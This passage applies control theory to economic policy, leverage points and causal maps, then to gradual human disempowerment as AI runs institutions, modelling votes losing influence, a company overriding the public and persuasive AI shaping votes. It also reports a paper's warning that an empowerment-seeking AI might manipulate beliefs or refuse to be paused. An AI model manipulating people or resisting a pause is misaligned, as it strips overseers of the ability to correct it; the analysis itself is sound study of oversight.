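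Barlevy shows that robust control does not always recommend stronger policy responses. Some economists had thought it did, because its early applications to monetary policy all recommended them. In a version of Brainard's problem where the government knows only that one unit of its instrument has an effect between 0.5 and 2, the policy with the mildest worst case is 0.8z. This happens to match Brainard's answer for k = 1 and v = 0.25.

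### Rules that work tolerably in several models

Robust control protects against small errors in the reference model. But economists disagree about basics, such as whether people look ahead when they set prices, and their competing models differ by more than a small error term can represent.

*Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules Under Model Uncertainty* (Levin, Wieland and Williams, 1998) tests rules designed for one model in three others. Simple rules for how much a central bank should change its current interest rate worked almost as well in the other models as in their own. More complicated rules could be tuned closely to one model but typically did badly in the others.

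Levin and Williams (2003), in *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models*, made the test harder by choosing three models that differ more from one another. In the first, inflation and output depend entirely on what people expect. In the second, they depend only on the past, and expected future policy has no effect. The third mixes the two.

The best rules for the first model are often "super-inertial", which means that the interest rate responds to its own previous value with a coefficient above 1. A small rise would lead to ever larger ones if nothing else changed. When people look ahead, the prospect of those rises lowers spending and inflation at once, so the bank never has to carry them out. In the backward-looking model nobody reacts to the prospect, and such rules make the economy unstable. The toy economy is backward-looking too, and any rule with a coefficient above 1.39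 on last period's rate makes it unstable, however the rule responds to output and inflation. (With such a rule, the three eigenvalues multiply to 0.72 times the coefficient, so above 1.39 at least one of them must exceed 1 in magnitude.)

Levin and Williams then looked for rules that do well on average across the three models, and for rules whose worst result is as good as possible. Rules that adjust the interest rate with moderate inertia did well in all three, provided the bank cared about both output and inflation. Large departures from the best rule do little harm in the forward-looking model but a lot in the backward-looking one, so a compromise rule can stay closer to the backward-looking model's best rule without doing much worse in the forward-looking model. If the bank cared only about inflation, no simple rule did well in every model.

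Levin and Williams also mention an interpretation that may be closer to how central banks work. Each member of a policy committee believes in a different model, and a robust rule is one that nobody thinks best but everybody can accept. Three models are still a tiny sample of the possible ones, as they acknowledge, and a rule that works in all three could fail in a fourth.

### Sims's objections and the replies

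Minimax chooses the policy whose worst case is least bad. The economist Christopher Sims criticizes this approach in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), partly because it violates the sure-thing principle, which says that if you would prefer one option whichever way an uncertain event turned out, you should prefer it before you know the outcome.

A 1961 thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg shows the conflict. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone who looks at the worst case would rather bet on red than on black, since there may be no black balls. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", because the first is certain to cover 60 balls and the second may cover only 30. Adding yellow to both bets reverses the choice, though it should make no difference. Sims warns that people who choose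 this way can accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

Barlevy replies that this is a matter of taste. Experiments find that many people choose as in Ellsberg's examples, and it is not illogical for a policymaker who understands the consequences to still prefer to guard against the worst. That seems a fair defence of someone's private bets, but it is less convincing for a central bank, which has to justify its choices to people who may not share its taste.

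Another objection, from Lars Svensson, is that a very unlikely model can determine the policy. Defenders answer that without probabilities nobody can call a model unlikely, and that a policy designed for the worst case usually does well in similar cases too. But one of Barlevy's own results partly supports the objection. If an instrument's effect lies between 0.01 and 2, the minimax policy is almost the full setting, 0.995z. If the range starts at −0.01 instead, the minimax policy is to do nothing. The worst-case losses differ by only 2 percent, but if the true effect is 1, the first policy solves nearly the whole problem and the second solves none of it.

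Sims's more serious objection is that the robust-control studies examined small uncertainties and assumed away the large ones. They allowed for errors in the coefficients of a model near its resting point, but not for doubt about whether inflation affects output in the long run, or for the danger that interest rates fall to zero and the central bank loses control of prices to whoever sets fiscal policy.

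Working only with deviations from the normal level can hide even Brainard's effect. Suppose a policymaker must normally offset a pressure of 4, with k = 1 and v = 0.25. Uncertainty lowers the normal policy setting from 4 to 3.2. A study that measured only deviations would miss this change and show only that the response to an extra pressure of 0.5 falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

Levin and Williams's results support this objection, because the differences between their rival models were far larger than the statistical errors within any one model. An appeal to taste does not answer it. Sims still sees a use for minimax calculations. A policymaker can ask what beliefs would make the minimax policy best on average, and then decide whether those beliefs are reasonable.

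Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, did this with four models that the European Central Bank used for policy analysis. Full insurance against the worst of the four reduced average performance only moderately. But to justify full insurance, a committee would have to favour one of the models strongly, so a committee that gave all four some credit would have reason to insure less than fully.

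Hansen and Sargent's *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (2023) separates doubt about how much weight each model deserves from doubt that any of them is right. The earlier debate often treated the two as one. Climate policy, which the paper gives as a field of "deep uncertainties", involves both. A government with five climate models may not know which to trust most, and if all five leave out the same feedback, no choice of weights will correct the omission. Detection-error probabilities are also less useful here than for interest rates, because past data contain little information about a climate much warmer than any on record. The government would have to decide largely by judgement how large an error to prepare for.

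## Leverage points compared with formal controllability

Robust control guards against errors in A and B, but it still assumes that the policymaker can't change either matrix. Governments do change them, for example by building railways, publishing school results or giving a central bank a new mandate. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows thought such changes usually matter more than the settings of existing instruments. Her 1999 essay *Leverage Points* ranks twelve places to intervene in a system. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, with a rough counterpart for each in the state model.

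| Place to intervene | Counterpart in the state model |
|---|---|
| Numbers such as taxes, subsidies and standards | An input u if someone keeps adjusting it, otherwise a coefficient in A or B |
| Sizes of buffers, such as reserves | The persistence of a variable, in A |
| Physical structure, such as roads or a population's age structure | The state variables and the nonzero entries of A |
| Lengths of delays | Extra state variables, or slower coefficients in A |
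| Strength of balancing feedback | Entries of A, or the rule that links u to the state |
| Gain of reinforcing feedback | Entries of A that can produce eigenvalues above 1 |
| Who has access to information | C for an outside analyst, A for people who respond to it |
| Rules, such as incentives and constraints | Which inputs exist, who sets them and within what limits; often A too |
| Power to change the system's own structure | New variables, with a new A, B and C |
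| Goals | The targets, or A if people inside the system pursue the new goals |
| The paradigm behind the goals and rules | The choice of what to model and what to want |
| Power to step outside any paradigm | None |

Meadows ranked numbers last on her list of leverage points, although she estimated that they get well over 90 percent of people's attention. She called the list a work in progress and wrote that exceptions could move any item up or down. A number can have great leverage if changing it sets off something higher on the list. In the tipping-point model, for example, a slightly larger input can permanently move the system to a different resting point. Meadows also expected changes near the top of the list to meet the most resistance.

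Donella Meadows passed on an anecdote about identical Dutch houses, some with the electricity meter in the basement and others with it in the front hall. Households with the meter in the hall used about 30 percent less electricity. A new meter read only by an outside analyst adds a row to the output matrix C and leaves behaviour unchanged. Here the residents saw the readings, and their consumption came to depend on what they had used before, so the meter changed the state matrix A.

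### What the rank tests hold fixed

The rank tests use K, which is calculated from A and B, and O, which is calculated from A and C. They therefore take as given nearly everything in the table after its first row. For example, the central bank shared by the two identical regions cannot affect the difference between their output gaps, but a government could respond in several ways that the tests leave out.

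| Change | Part of the model | Rank of K | Difference left after two periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new interest rate | u | 1 | 64% |
| Easier migration between the regions | A | 1 | 36% |
| Transfers from one region to the other | B | 2 | Whatever the government chooses |
| Caring only about the average gap | F | 1, which is now enough | 64% |

In the second row, migration moves a tenth of the difference from one region to the other each period, so the first region follows g₁' = 0.7g₁ + 0.1g₂ − 0.5r and the second follows the same equation with g₁ and g₂ swapped. The rank is 1 with or without migration, so the test shows no improvement. But with migration the difference shrinks to 0.6 of its previous value each period instead of 0.8, so it halves in less than half the time.

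Controllability matters for feedback that runs through the policymaker. If a system is controllable, a policymaker who sees the state can choose a rule that sets the eigenvalues to any values, as long as complex ones come in conjugate pairs. The dead-beat rule, for instance, changes the toy economy's eigenvalues from 0.8 and 0.9 to zero. The rank test therefore applies to the balancing loop that a central bank adds, but not to the loops among households and firms.

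The word "goal" has two meanings here. Changing F in the last row changes what counts as success but not the economy itself. Meadows was thinking more of the goals that people inside a system pursue. If firms start aiming for market share instead of profit, they respond differently to prices, which changes A and may change the rank of K.

### World Dynamics as a network

*Controlling complex policy problems* (Schoenenberger and Tanase, 2017) used structural controllability to look for leverage points in a model from system dynamics, the field in which Meadows worked. Jay Forrester founded the field in the 1950s and described systems by their stocks, which accumulate over time, and the flows that fill or drain them. His 1971 World Dynamics model has five stocks: population, natural resources, capital, pollution and the share of capital in agriculture.

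Schoenenberger and Tanase represented the model's variables and parameters as 64 nodes and the direct influences between them as 93 arrows. Using maximum matching, they found 34 driver nodes and concluded that directly controlling these, 53 percent of the total, would be enough to steer the whole model.

They also ranked the nodes by control centrality, a measure introduced by Liu, Slotine and Barabási. To calculate it, the analyst gives an input to a single node, finds the rank of K for almost all strengths of influence, and divides that rank by the number of nodes. A node that could control the whole network alone would score 1. The scores in World Dynamics ran from 0.02 to 0.44, equivalent to 1 to 28 nodes.

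In *Structural Analysis of System Dynamics Models*, Schoenenberger, Schmid and colleagues (2021) tested the ranking by changing four high-scoring and four low-scoring nodes by 10 percent, one at a time, and comparing the simulated paths with the original run by eye. They report that changing a high-scoring node significantly affected the paths of all the stocks, while changing a low-scoring one affected none of them.

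The contrast is complete, but the test was easy to pass. The lowest scores correspond to 1 or 2 nodes out of 64, and those nodes reach little beyond the model's quality-of-life index. Forrester calculated that index from the rest of the model, and it affects nothing else. Because no path leads from these nodes to a stock, even a change of 1,000 percent would have had no effect. Following the arrows by hand would have shown this.

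### Five stocks or 64 nodes

Only the stocks carry the effects of the past forward. Their current values and the parameters determine everything else in the model at that moment. The state therefore consists of five numbers, the values of the stocks, and no input can control more than five dimensions. A score equivalent to 28 nodes is more than five times that limit.

*Structural Control Analysis of System Dynamics Models* (2020) explains the mismatch. In the networks that Lin's theory covers, an arrow means that one variable affects another's rate of change. Many arrows in a system dynamics diagram instead stand for an immediate calculation, and the variables between stocks are intermediate steps.

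In World Dynamics, every stock affects its own rate of change, and population affects the other four. An analyst who draws a network of the five stocks can therefore include an arrow from each stock to itself, which reduces the number of driver nodes from 34 to 1. The lower count isn't much help to a government either, since it depends on assuming linear effects, unrelated coefficients and unlimited inputs. But because the count for the same model can be 34 or 1 depending on how the network is drawn, it is a poor measure of how hard the world is to steer.

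Many of the extra drivers are parameters drawn as nodes. If the toy economy is drawn in the same way, the interest rate and the coefficients 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 become nodes alongside output and inflation, making seven. Nothing points to the rate or the coefficients, so all five are driver nodes. That is 71 percent of the network, even though the interest rate alone can control the economy. The 20 parameters in World Dynamics account for 20 of its 34 drivers for the same reason. Five of these parameters are the starting values of the stocks, such as the world's population in 1900, which no policy can change.

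Changing a parameter also differs from adding an input, because an input adds a chosen amount each period, while a coefficient multiplies a variable's current value. Changing the toy economy's coefficients therefore has no effect when output and inflation are both zero and the interest rate is neutral.

When a coefficient isn't zero, the effect of changing it depends on numbers that control centrality doesn't include. The coefficients 0.2 and 0.9 in the inflation equation both have a control centrality of 2 nodes out of 7. An output gap held at 1 eventually produces inflation of 2. Raising the 0.2 by 10 percent increases that to 2.2, while raising the 0.9 by 10 percent increases it to 20. The interest rate scores higher than either coefficient, at 3 out of 7, although the bank would lose all control over inflation if the 0.2 were zero.

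*Structural Control Analysis* distinguishes inputs from parameters by the rule that only inputs change the levels at which stocks settle. The rule fits a warehouse, where the desired supply is an input and the time taken to adjust to it is a parameter. The rule fails for the coefficient 0.9, a parameter that can change the level at which inflation settles by a factor of ten.

Engineers want a machine to be fully controllable, but the paper points out that a social model able to follow any path explains very little. A model is more convincing if it rules out paths that real societies never take, so failing a controllability test may count in its favour.

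### A harder test on a polluted lake

Schoenenberger and colleagues later repeated the experiment on a model of a shallow lake, where phosphorus from farms can suddenly cause an algal bloom in clear water. The model has three stocks and 22 nodes. This time they compared only parameters, and even the low-scoring ones could reach the stocks.

Four parameters scored 0.41 and eight scored 0.32. Schoenenberger and colleagues raised the top four and four of the others, chosen at random, by 10 percent, one at a time. All eight changes altered the curve of phosphorus in the water over time. Raising the low-scoring parameters shifted the curve in time, while raising two of the high-scoring ones changed its shape. This gives the ranking some support, though much less than the first test seemed to. Raising three high-scoring parameters together had little more effect than raising just one of them, the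 amount of phosphorus that farms import.

They again judged the results by eye and left a method for combined changes to future research. They conclude that their methods seem most valuable for complex models and less suited to simple ones. They also accept that analysing structure alone gives less detail than methods that link structure to behaviour.

Control centrality depends only on which arrows exist, so two other tools supplement it. One traces each path from a policy to an outcome to determine whether it raises or lowers the outcome, and how slowly. The other searches for pairs of feedback loops in which an unintended effect undermines the intended one, and suggests new variables or links to counter the unintended effect. This tool does not use controllability, and it is the only one of the three that looks for the kind of structural changes Meadows ranked above changes to numerical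 parameters.

### A causal map of the Humber

Most communities have no simulation model of themselves. *A Web-based Tool for Identifying Strategic Intervention Points in Complex Systems* (Moschoyiannis, Elia and colleagues, 2016) uses a map of the Humber region in England, where people hoped to replace fossil fuels with energy from crops and waste. Thirteen local people from industry, local government and charities drew the map in a one-day workshop, and a similar group checked it three months later.

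If the region imported its crops, the matching method gave six possible control sets of six factors each. One set contained habitat regulations, international instability, infrastructure, flood risk, land for energy crops, and knowledge. If the region grew the crops itself, the method gave three sets of five factors.

Nothing on the map influences international instability, so it has to be in every set. The participants thought it was impossible to control, so nobody could carry out any of the plans literally. But the region doesn't need to choose the level of international instability, just as a central bank doesn't need to choose the world oil price. Output controllability, with jobs and energy production as targets, would have been closer to what the participants wanted.

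The fall from six factors to five is also hard to interpret. When crops are grown locally, habitat regulations and flood risk restrict the land available for them, and the crops compete with buildings for space. The map shows these new constraints as extra arrows, which can lower the number of driver nodes but never raise it.

Moschoyiannis and colleagues turned to structural methods because different formulas for simulating the map had given inconsistent results. Their method does not work for factors that influence their own future values, as jobs and infrastructure surely do. They acknowledge this, and also that the results are sensitive to changes in the map and do not show how to influence a factor. The simulations did consistently rank energy production, by-products, feedstock, competitiveness and jobs near the top. Of these five, Moschoyiannis and colleagues name only by-products as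 a control factor.

The most useful result may have come from asking each group what it could influence. Industry rated by-products as easy to control, while local authorities rated them as hard. Local authorities also rated their control over flood risk higher than industry rated its own. In the state model, these differences mean that each group has its own input matrix B. By comparing the ratings, participants could see whom they would need as partners, and this finding holds even if the matching is wrong.

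### Ranking factors by their position

Other researchers rank the factors in causal diagrams without using control theory. In *Quantifying a Systems Map* (2016), McGlashan, Johnstone and colleagues analysed a diagram of childhood obesity and found known drivers of obesity among the most central variables. Common measures of centrality in this work are betweenness, which is high for a factor that lies on many of the shortest chains between other factors, and closeness, which is high for a factor with short chains to the rest.

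In *Using network analysis to identify leverage points based on causal loop diagrams* (2023), Crielaard, Quax and colleagues tested whether the rankings change when the diagram is redrawn. They drew five defensible diagrams of one system, in which people's weight affects what their group considers normal, and that norm affects how they eat and exercise. They calculated each measure with and without the directions of the arrows. Only closeness with directions gave a mostly consistent ranking across the five diagrams.

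Two of the diagrams differed only in whether they included a variable defined as the difference between two others, so they would have produced identical simulations. Adding intermediate steps to the original diagram moved individual weight above the group norm in the betweenness ranking. A health department that followed that ranking would have helped individuals change their diets instead of running a community-wide campaign.

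Driver counts have the same problem, as the 64 nodes showed, but not all of Crielaard and colleagues' objections apply to controllability. A rank test accounts for the direction of arrows, does not assume that influence takes the shortest route, and can assess several inputs together. Structural tests do share two of the faults, because they ignore whether an influence is positive or negative and treat overlapping factors as separate.

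Crielaard and colleagues criticized the use of network analysis to pick leverage points from causal diagrams. They found 29 papers that did this, 22 of them published from 2021 onwards. *Systems Modeling of the Water-Energy-Food-Ecosystems Nexus*, a later study of a dry region in southern Spain, also used network analysis to identify potential leverage points.

Work presented in 2026 is more careful. *Screening potential leverage points in complex systems using an analytical framework* ranks factors by centrality but treats the result as a list of hypotheses to simulate later, not as proof that a leverage point exists. *Diagrams-to-Dynamics (D2D)* simulates possible interventions directly, after users label each variable as a stock, flow, auxiliary or constant, and allows for the unknown strengths of influence. In a comparison, its rankings agreed better than centrality rankings with those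 of a model built from data on the same diagram.

### Do the rankings predict which policies succeed?

The tests on World Dynamics and the lake, and the comparison in *Diagrams-to-Dynamics*, all check a ranking against a simulation rather than against the results of a real policy. According to *Participatory systems mapping*, a review of population health research, 21 of 123 papers used these maps to find leverage points, and only 5 used them to monitor or evaluate an intervention or policy.

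Evidence from other fields casts doubt on centrality as a guide to leverage points. Crielaard and colleagues cite a study in which removing a structurally important person from a criminal network made the network stronger, and mental health research in which central symptoms did not necessarily predict how the other symptoms would develop. The nearest evidence on driver nodes, Jiang and Lai's work on simulated pollinators, is also discouraging.

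No such test supports Meadows's order either. She based it on long experience with models and on examples. Several of its upper levels would be hard to test because nobody can assign a new paradigm to randomly chosen towns. Researchers could test the middle of the list more easily, for example by checking whether towns that gave residents new information changed more than towns that adjusted a charge, when the two policies cost about the same.

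Until such evidence exists, Meadows's list is best used to suggest more options before anyone builds a model, and the rank tests to check what each option makes possible. For the two regions, the list might lead a government to consider migration and transfers as well as interest rates. The rank test would show that only transfers let the government choose both output gaps, and the eigenvalues would show how much migration could achieve without transfers.

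## Whether people can steer a society through AI-run processes

Companies and governments may also change A and B unintentionally by handing work over to AI systems. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this handover could permanently disempower humanity even if AI improves only in small steps and never seizes power.

They argue that two things keep economies, states and cultures roughly in line with what people want. One is explicit control, such as voting and consumer choice. The other is that institutions need people to function. For example, even an unelected government has a reason to keep its citizens healthy if it depends on their work and taxes. Both may weaken as AI replaces human labour and thinking. If people lose influence in one area, they can also lose it in others, because economic power shapes political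 decisions and cultural change alters how people vote and buy.

80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes how people might lose the ability to steer society even while AI systems follow their instructions. In its scenario, the first companies and politicians to adopt AI do well, so competitors copy them. Later, when a board overrules its AI, the company's share price collapses, and officials find that they don't understand their systems well enough to change them. Signs that the systems serve people badly may appear only after the systems have become this hard to overrule or change.

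### A city budget run by AI

This argument can be translated into the state model, though that is an interpretation not found in the 2025 paper. Votes and purchases are inputs, so if they lose effect, the entries of B shrink. An institution's need for people is a link in A from people's welfare to the institution's behaviour. C matters because people can correct only what they can see in their records.

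Suppose an AI system allocates a city's budget. Let w be the residents' welfare and s the priority that the system gives to their needs over cutting costs, both measured from their normal levels:

w' = 0.8w + 0.3s

s' = 0.9s + hu

The input u is the public's vote on the system's priorities. It runs from −1, if everyone wants less weight on residents' needs, to 1, if everyone wants more. The coefficient h is the effect of the vote on the system.

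The columns of K are (0, h) and (0.3h, 0.9h), so K has rank 2 for every h other than zero. If everyone votes for more in every period, s settles at 10h and welfare at 15h, which is the highest welfare that votes can sustain. Reducing h from 0.5 to 0.005 lowers that maximum from 7.5 to 0.075, but the rank is still 2. The votes' loss of influence would show up in the distance to uncontrollability, which is at most 0.005 when h is 0.005.

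We can now add the city's need for its residents. Suppose that whenever welfare is a point below normal, the system raises its priority by 0.1, because the city would otherwise lose workers and taxpayers. Suppose also that competition with other cities lowers the priority by 0.1 each period:

s' = 0.9s − 0.1w + hu − 0.1

If AI takes over the work and the city no longer needs its residents, the term −0.1w disappears. The table shows where welfare settles.

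| Effect of votes h | Does the city need its residents? | Welfare with a tied vote | Welfare if everyone votes for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Yes | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | No | −1.5 | 6 |
| 0.005 | Yes | −0.6 | −0.57 |
| 0.005 | No | −1.5 | −1.43 |

The city's need for its residents limits both falls and rises in welfare, so a strong vote achieves more without that need. When votes are weak, that need is almost the only protection left. Losing it doesn't change K, because the coefficient −0.1 doesn't appear in K. Once h is below 0.1, no vote can bring welfare back to normal, whether or not the city needs its residents.

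The observability test is more informative. In either version, both variables can be calculated from a record of welfare. When there is no competitive pressure and the city doesn't need its residents, for example, s(0) = [w(1) − 0.8w(0)]/0.3. A statistical office that surveys residents can therefore infer the system's priorities without access to the system. If only the priorities are public and the city doesn't need its residents, O has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0.9), so its rank is 1 and welfare can't be inferred from any record of priorities, however long. When the city does need them, the second row is (−0.1, 0.9) and the rank is 2, because welfare then affects priorities. If an institution stops depending on people, it may therefore also stop producing evidence about how they are doing.

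Votes may also depend partly on the system, since AI can be persuasive. Suppose each point of s adds 0.1 to u, because residents come to approve of what the system already does. With h = 0.5, this raises the persistence of s from 0.9 to 0.95. In a city that doesn't need its residents, the same competitive pressure then lowers welfare by 3 instead of 1.5.

### Whose control?

Suppose the company that runs the system can also set the system's priorities, through an input v with a coefficient of 0.5. If an analyst puts both inputs in B, K has rank 2 even when h is zero. In that case, the city is controllable by the company but not by the residents. The residents would also lack control if another AI system set v. An analyst should therefore test each group's inputs separately.

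The company can also cancel the public's influence. If h is 0.005, the company can offset a unanimous vote using a hundredth of its own range. If h is 0.5 and the company automatically corrects most of any departure from its preferred priority, with v = −1.6s, the highest welfare that votes can sustain falls from 7.5 to 0.83 in the first version of the model. The vote still has the same immediate effect on the system, and K for the vote alone still has rank 2.

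More control over a society isn't always better. A society's complete state would include every citizen's health, income, friendships and opinions, and anyone who could steer all of these to chosen values would dominate the citizens, even after winning an election. Output controllability is more desirable, with shared outcomes such as public services as the targets and the public's choices as the inputs. It is reassuring if governments and companies cannot control private matters through their own inputs.

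Voters also disagree. If 60 percent want more weight on residents' needs and 40 percent want less, u is 0.2, and with h = 0.5 welfare in the first version settles at 1.5. An even split leaves welfare at zero, as if votes had no effect. A policy that doesn't follow one group's wishes is therefore weak evidence that voters have lost influence. The better test is whether the outcome changes when the vote does. A single vote also can't hold several AI-run services at independently chosen levels, because Tinbergen's rule requires at least as many instruments as targets. A public that delegates more services may therefore need more ways to intervene.

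Neck's objection to control theory in economics, that no single decision-maker stands outside the system, also applies to whole societies. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require a single controller. Their concern is that the combined effect of people's votes, purchases, strikes and resignations may shrink. Each person's influence can be tiny without anyone calling it disempowerment, as in a city of a million voters, where each has a coefficient of 0.0000005 when h is 0.5. The argument also doesn't assume that people controlled their institutions well in the past. 80,000 Hours accepts that societies have often produced wars and pollution, and claims only that on the whole they have served human interests.

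Some people might welcome a society that benevolent AI systems run well. In the example, the system could keep s at 5 on its own and deliver welfare of 7.5 with h at zero. A controllability test shows that residents couldn't correct the system if its priorities later changed, but it can't show whether the arrangement would be bad.

### Would people resist?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes things worse. They describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, but judging by history, people would probably organize, fight over the technology and adopt it at different speeds in different countries. Some of this could happen before AI becomes very powerful. The expectation of powerful AI could cause an abrupt social break, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity",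 just as a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a bank run.

The objection is partly unfair because votes and the need for workers are feedback that limits harm, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this feedback will weaken. In the example, if h is 0.5, residents can fully offset the competitive pressure by voting for more weight on their needs when welfare falls. If h is 0.005 and the city doesn't need them, even a unanimous vote leaves welfare at −1.43. Residents would then have to change the system by other means, and a strike is less effective when AI does the work.

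Jedlička's point about expectations is stronger. People who foresee the loss can act while their votes still count, for example by passing laws that keep h high. The 2025 paper's case therefore depends on resistance coming too late or being too weak, a political claim that neither side has tested.

AI could also help. According to 80,000 Hours, proposals by Kulveit and colleagues include AI delegates that represent people's interests and remain competitive. Such delegates might raise h, but people would then have to be able to steer them.

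### Attempts to measure human influence

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes an index of effective human agency, h, that runs from 0 to 1. It notes that people can keep formal authority after losing real influence, as when residents still vote but h is close to zero. It calls disempowerment permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. The index is conceptual shorthand, with no method yet for measuring it. It also doesn't show how influence is distributed among people, so a high value could describe a society that a few people control.

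*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) is closer to a controllability test. It defines human power as the capability to attain a wide variety of goals, and develops measures of individual and group power that an AI system could try to increase. But it doesn't study how people affect one another's power, which is much of politics. It also warns that an AI system pursuing this objective might manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse to be paused.

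*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in real conversations with AI systems. It distinguishes this "situational" disempowerment from deferring to AI, and from the more permanent and structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The situational and structural kinds could be connected if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone but produce work that reflects different values. Counting the conversations that involve disempowerment would still not measure how much influence people have over an institution.

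### Can users control an AI model?

Researchers have made more progress in testing AI models themselves. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys work that treats language models as dynamical systems and steers them through prompts or by changing their parameters or internal activity.

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) presents a controllability test that doesn't require knowing a model's equations. The state is the text of the conversation, the input is the user's next prompt, and the measurement is a score, such as how formal the reply is on a scale from 0 to 1. The researcher sends many random prompts from the same opening and records which scores occur. If the scale is divided into ten bands, 104 prompts are enough to find, with 95 percent confidence, every band that contains at least 5 percent of the replies. Repeating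 this from many openings shows which scores are reachable from nearly all of them.

Cheng and colleagues asked three small language models for stories with a given level of formality, and after each reply told the model how far off it was. Within five rounds, none could produce every level of formality. When the first request included five examples, two could, though their replies often overshot the target. In a separate comparison of models from one family, the larger ones covered more of the scale, but even the largest missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, while random replies would have missed by 0.33.

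People may be able to produce every outcome without knowing which request produces which outcome. Voters could face this problem with an AI-run agency if their votes changed its behaviour in ways they couldn't predict.

The guarantees apply only to the chosen requests, scoring method and openings, and results for small models are weak evidence about the strongest ones. A researcher can also restart a model from the same opening thousands of times, which is impossible with a society. More importantly, these experiments test a user's control over a model, and even a perfectly obedient model could give the company that runs it full control over a public service and leave the public with none.

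### Why counting human involvement isn't enough

Decrypt reported in October 2026 that about 88 percent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute to them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also found that humans remain involved in AI research, and it found no significant acceleration of that research overall. But in an interview published in late November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

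The figure of 88 percent counts an engineer who approves whatever the AI proposes the same as one who rejects a whole design, so it doesn't measure how much people change the result. It doesn't measure rank either. Many reviewers who can only speed up or delay a release have a combined rank of one, while a single person who sets separate goals for speed and safety has a rank of two. To measure how much people change the result, the lab could randomly vary how much human review each change gets and compare the resulting software, though this would show only its engineers' influence, not the public's.

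### Testing a real institution

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not notice a gradual loss of control until they have given up their authority. It calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment in military AI and suggests that studies over time might detect the loss early.

Suppose researchers want to test a benefits agency where an AI system decides which claims to handle first, and the first version of the budget model describes each town the agency serves. The researchers need human inputs that vary for reasons unrelated to welfare. If residents ask for more only when things are bad, the researchers can't separate the effect of the request from the effect of whatever made things bad. They could let residents' panels in 100 towns set the system's priorities and randomly choose whether each panel votes on a proposal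 to give urgent need more weight or less.

They don't need to see inside the system, because votes and welfare obey

w(t+2) = 1.7w(t+1) − 0.72w(t) + 0.3hu(t).

If researchers know the first two coefficients, and unpredictable shocks to this equation have a typical size of 0.1, they can estimate the effect 0.3h from 100 votes at +1 or −1 with a typical error of 0.01. When h is 0.5, the effect is 0.15, which would be unmistakable. When h is 0.005, the effect is 0.0015, and they would need about 18,000 votes to distinguish it from zero. But 100 votes would probably be enough to show that it is below the 0.03 needed to offset the competitive pressure in the budget example. Researchers can therefore show that people have too little influence without proving that they have none.

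They also need patience. If everyone votes for more in every period and h is 0.5, welfare rises to only 1.1 after five periods, although it eventually reaches 7.5.

The welfare records have to be independent of the system. If the agency reports satisfaction only among people whose claims it has settled, the system could raise the score by settling easy claims first, while people with difficult ones wait longer. A survey that draws its own sample of claimants would avoid this.

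Repeating the test every year would show whether influence is declining. If h started at 0.5 and fell by a fifth each year, it would drop below 0.1 in the eighth year. With 100 votes a year, researchers could detect the decline within about two years, while votes were still strong enough to offset the pressure.
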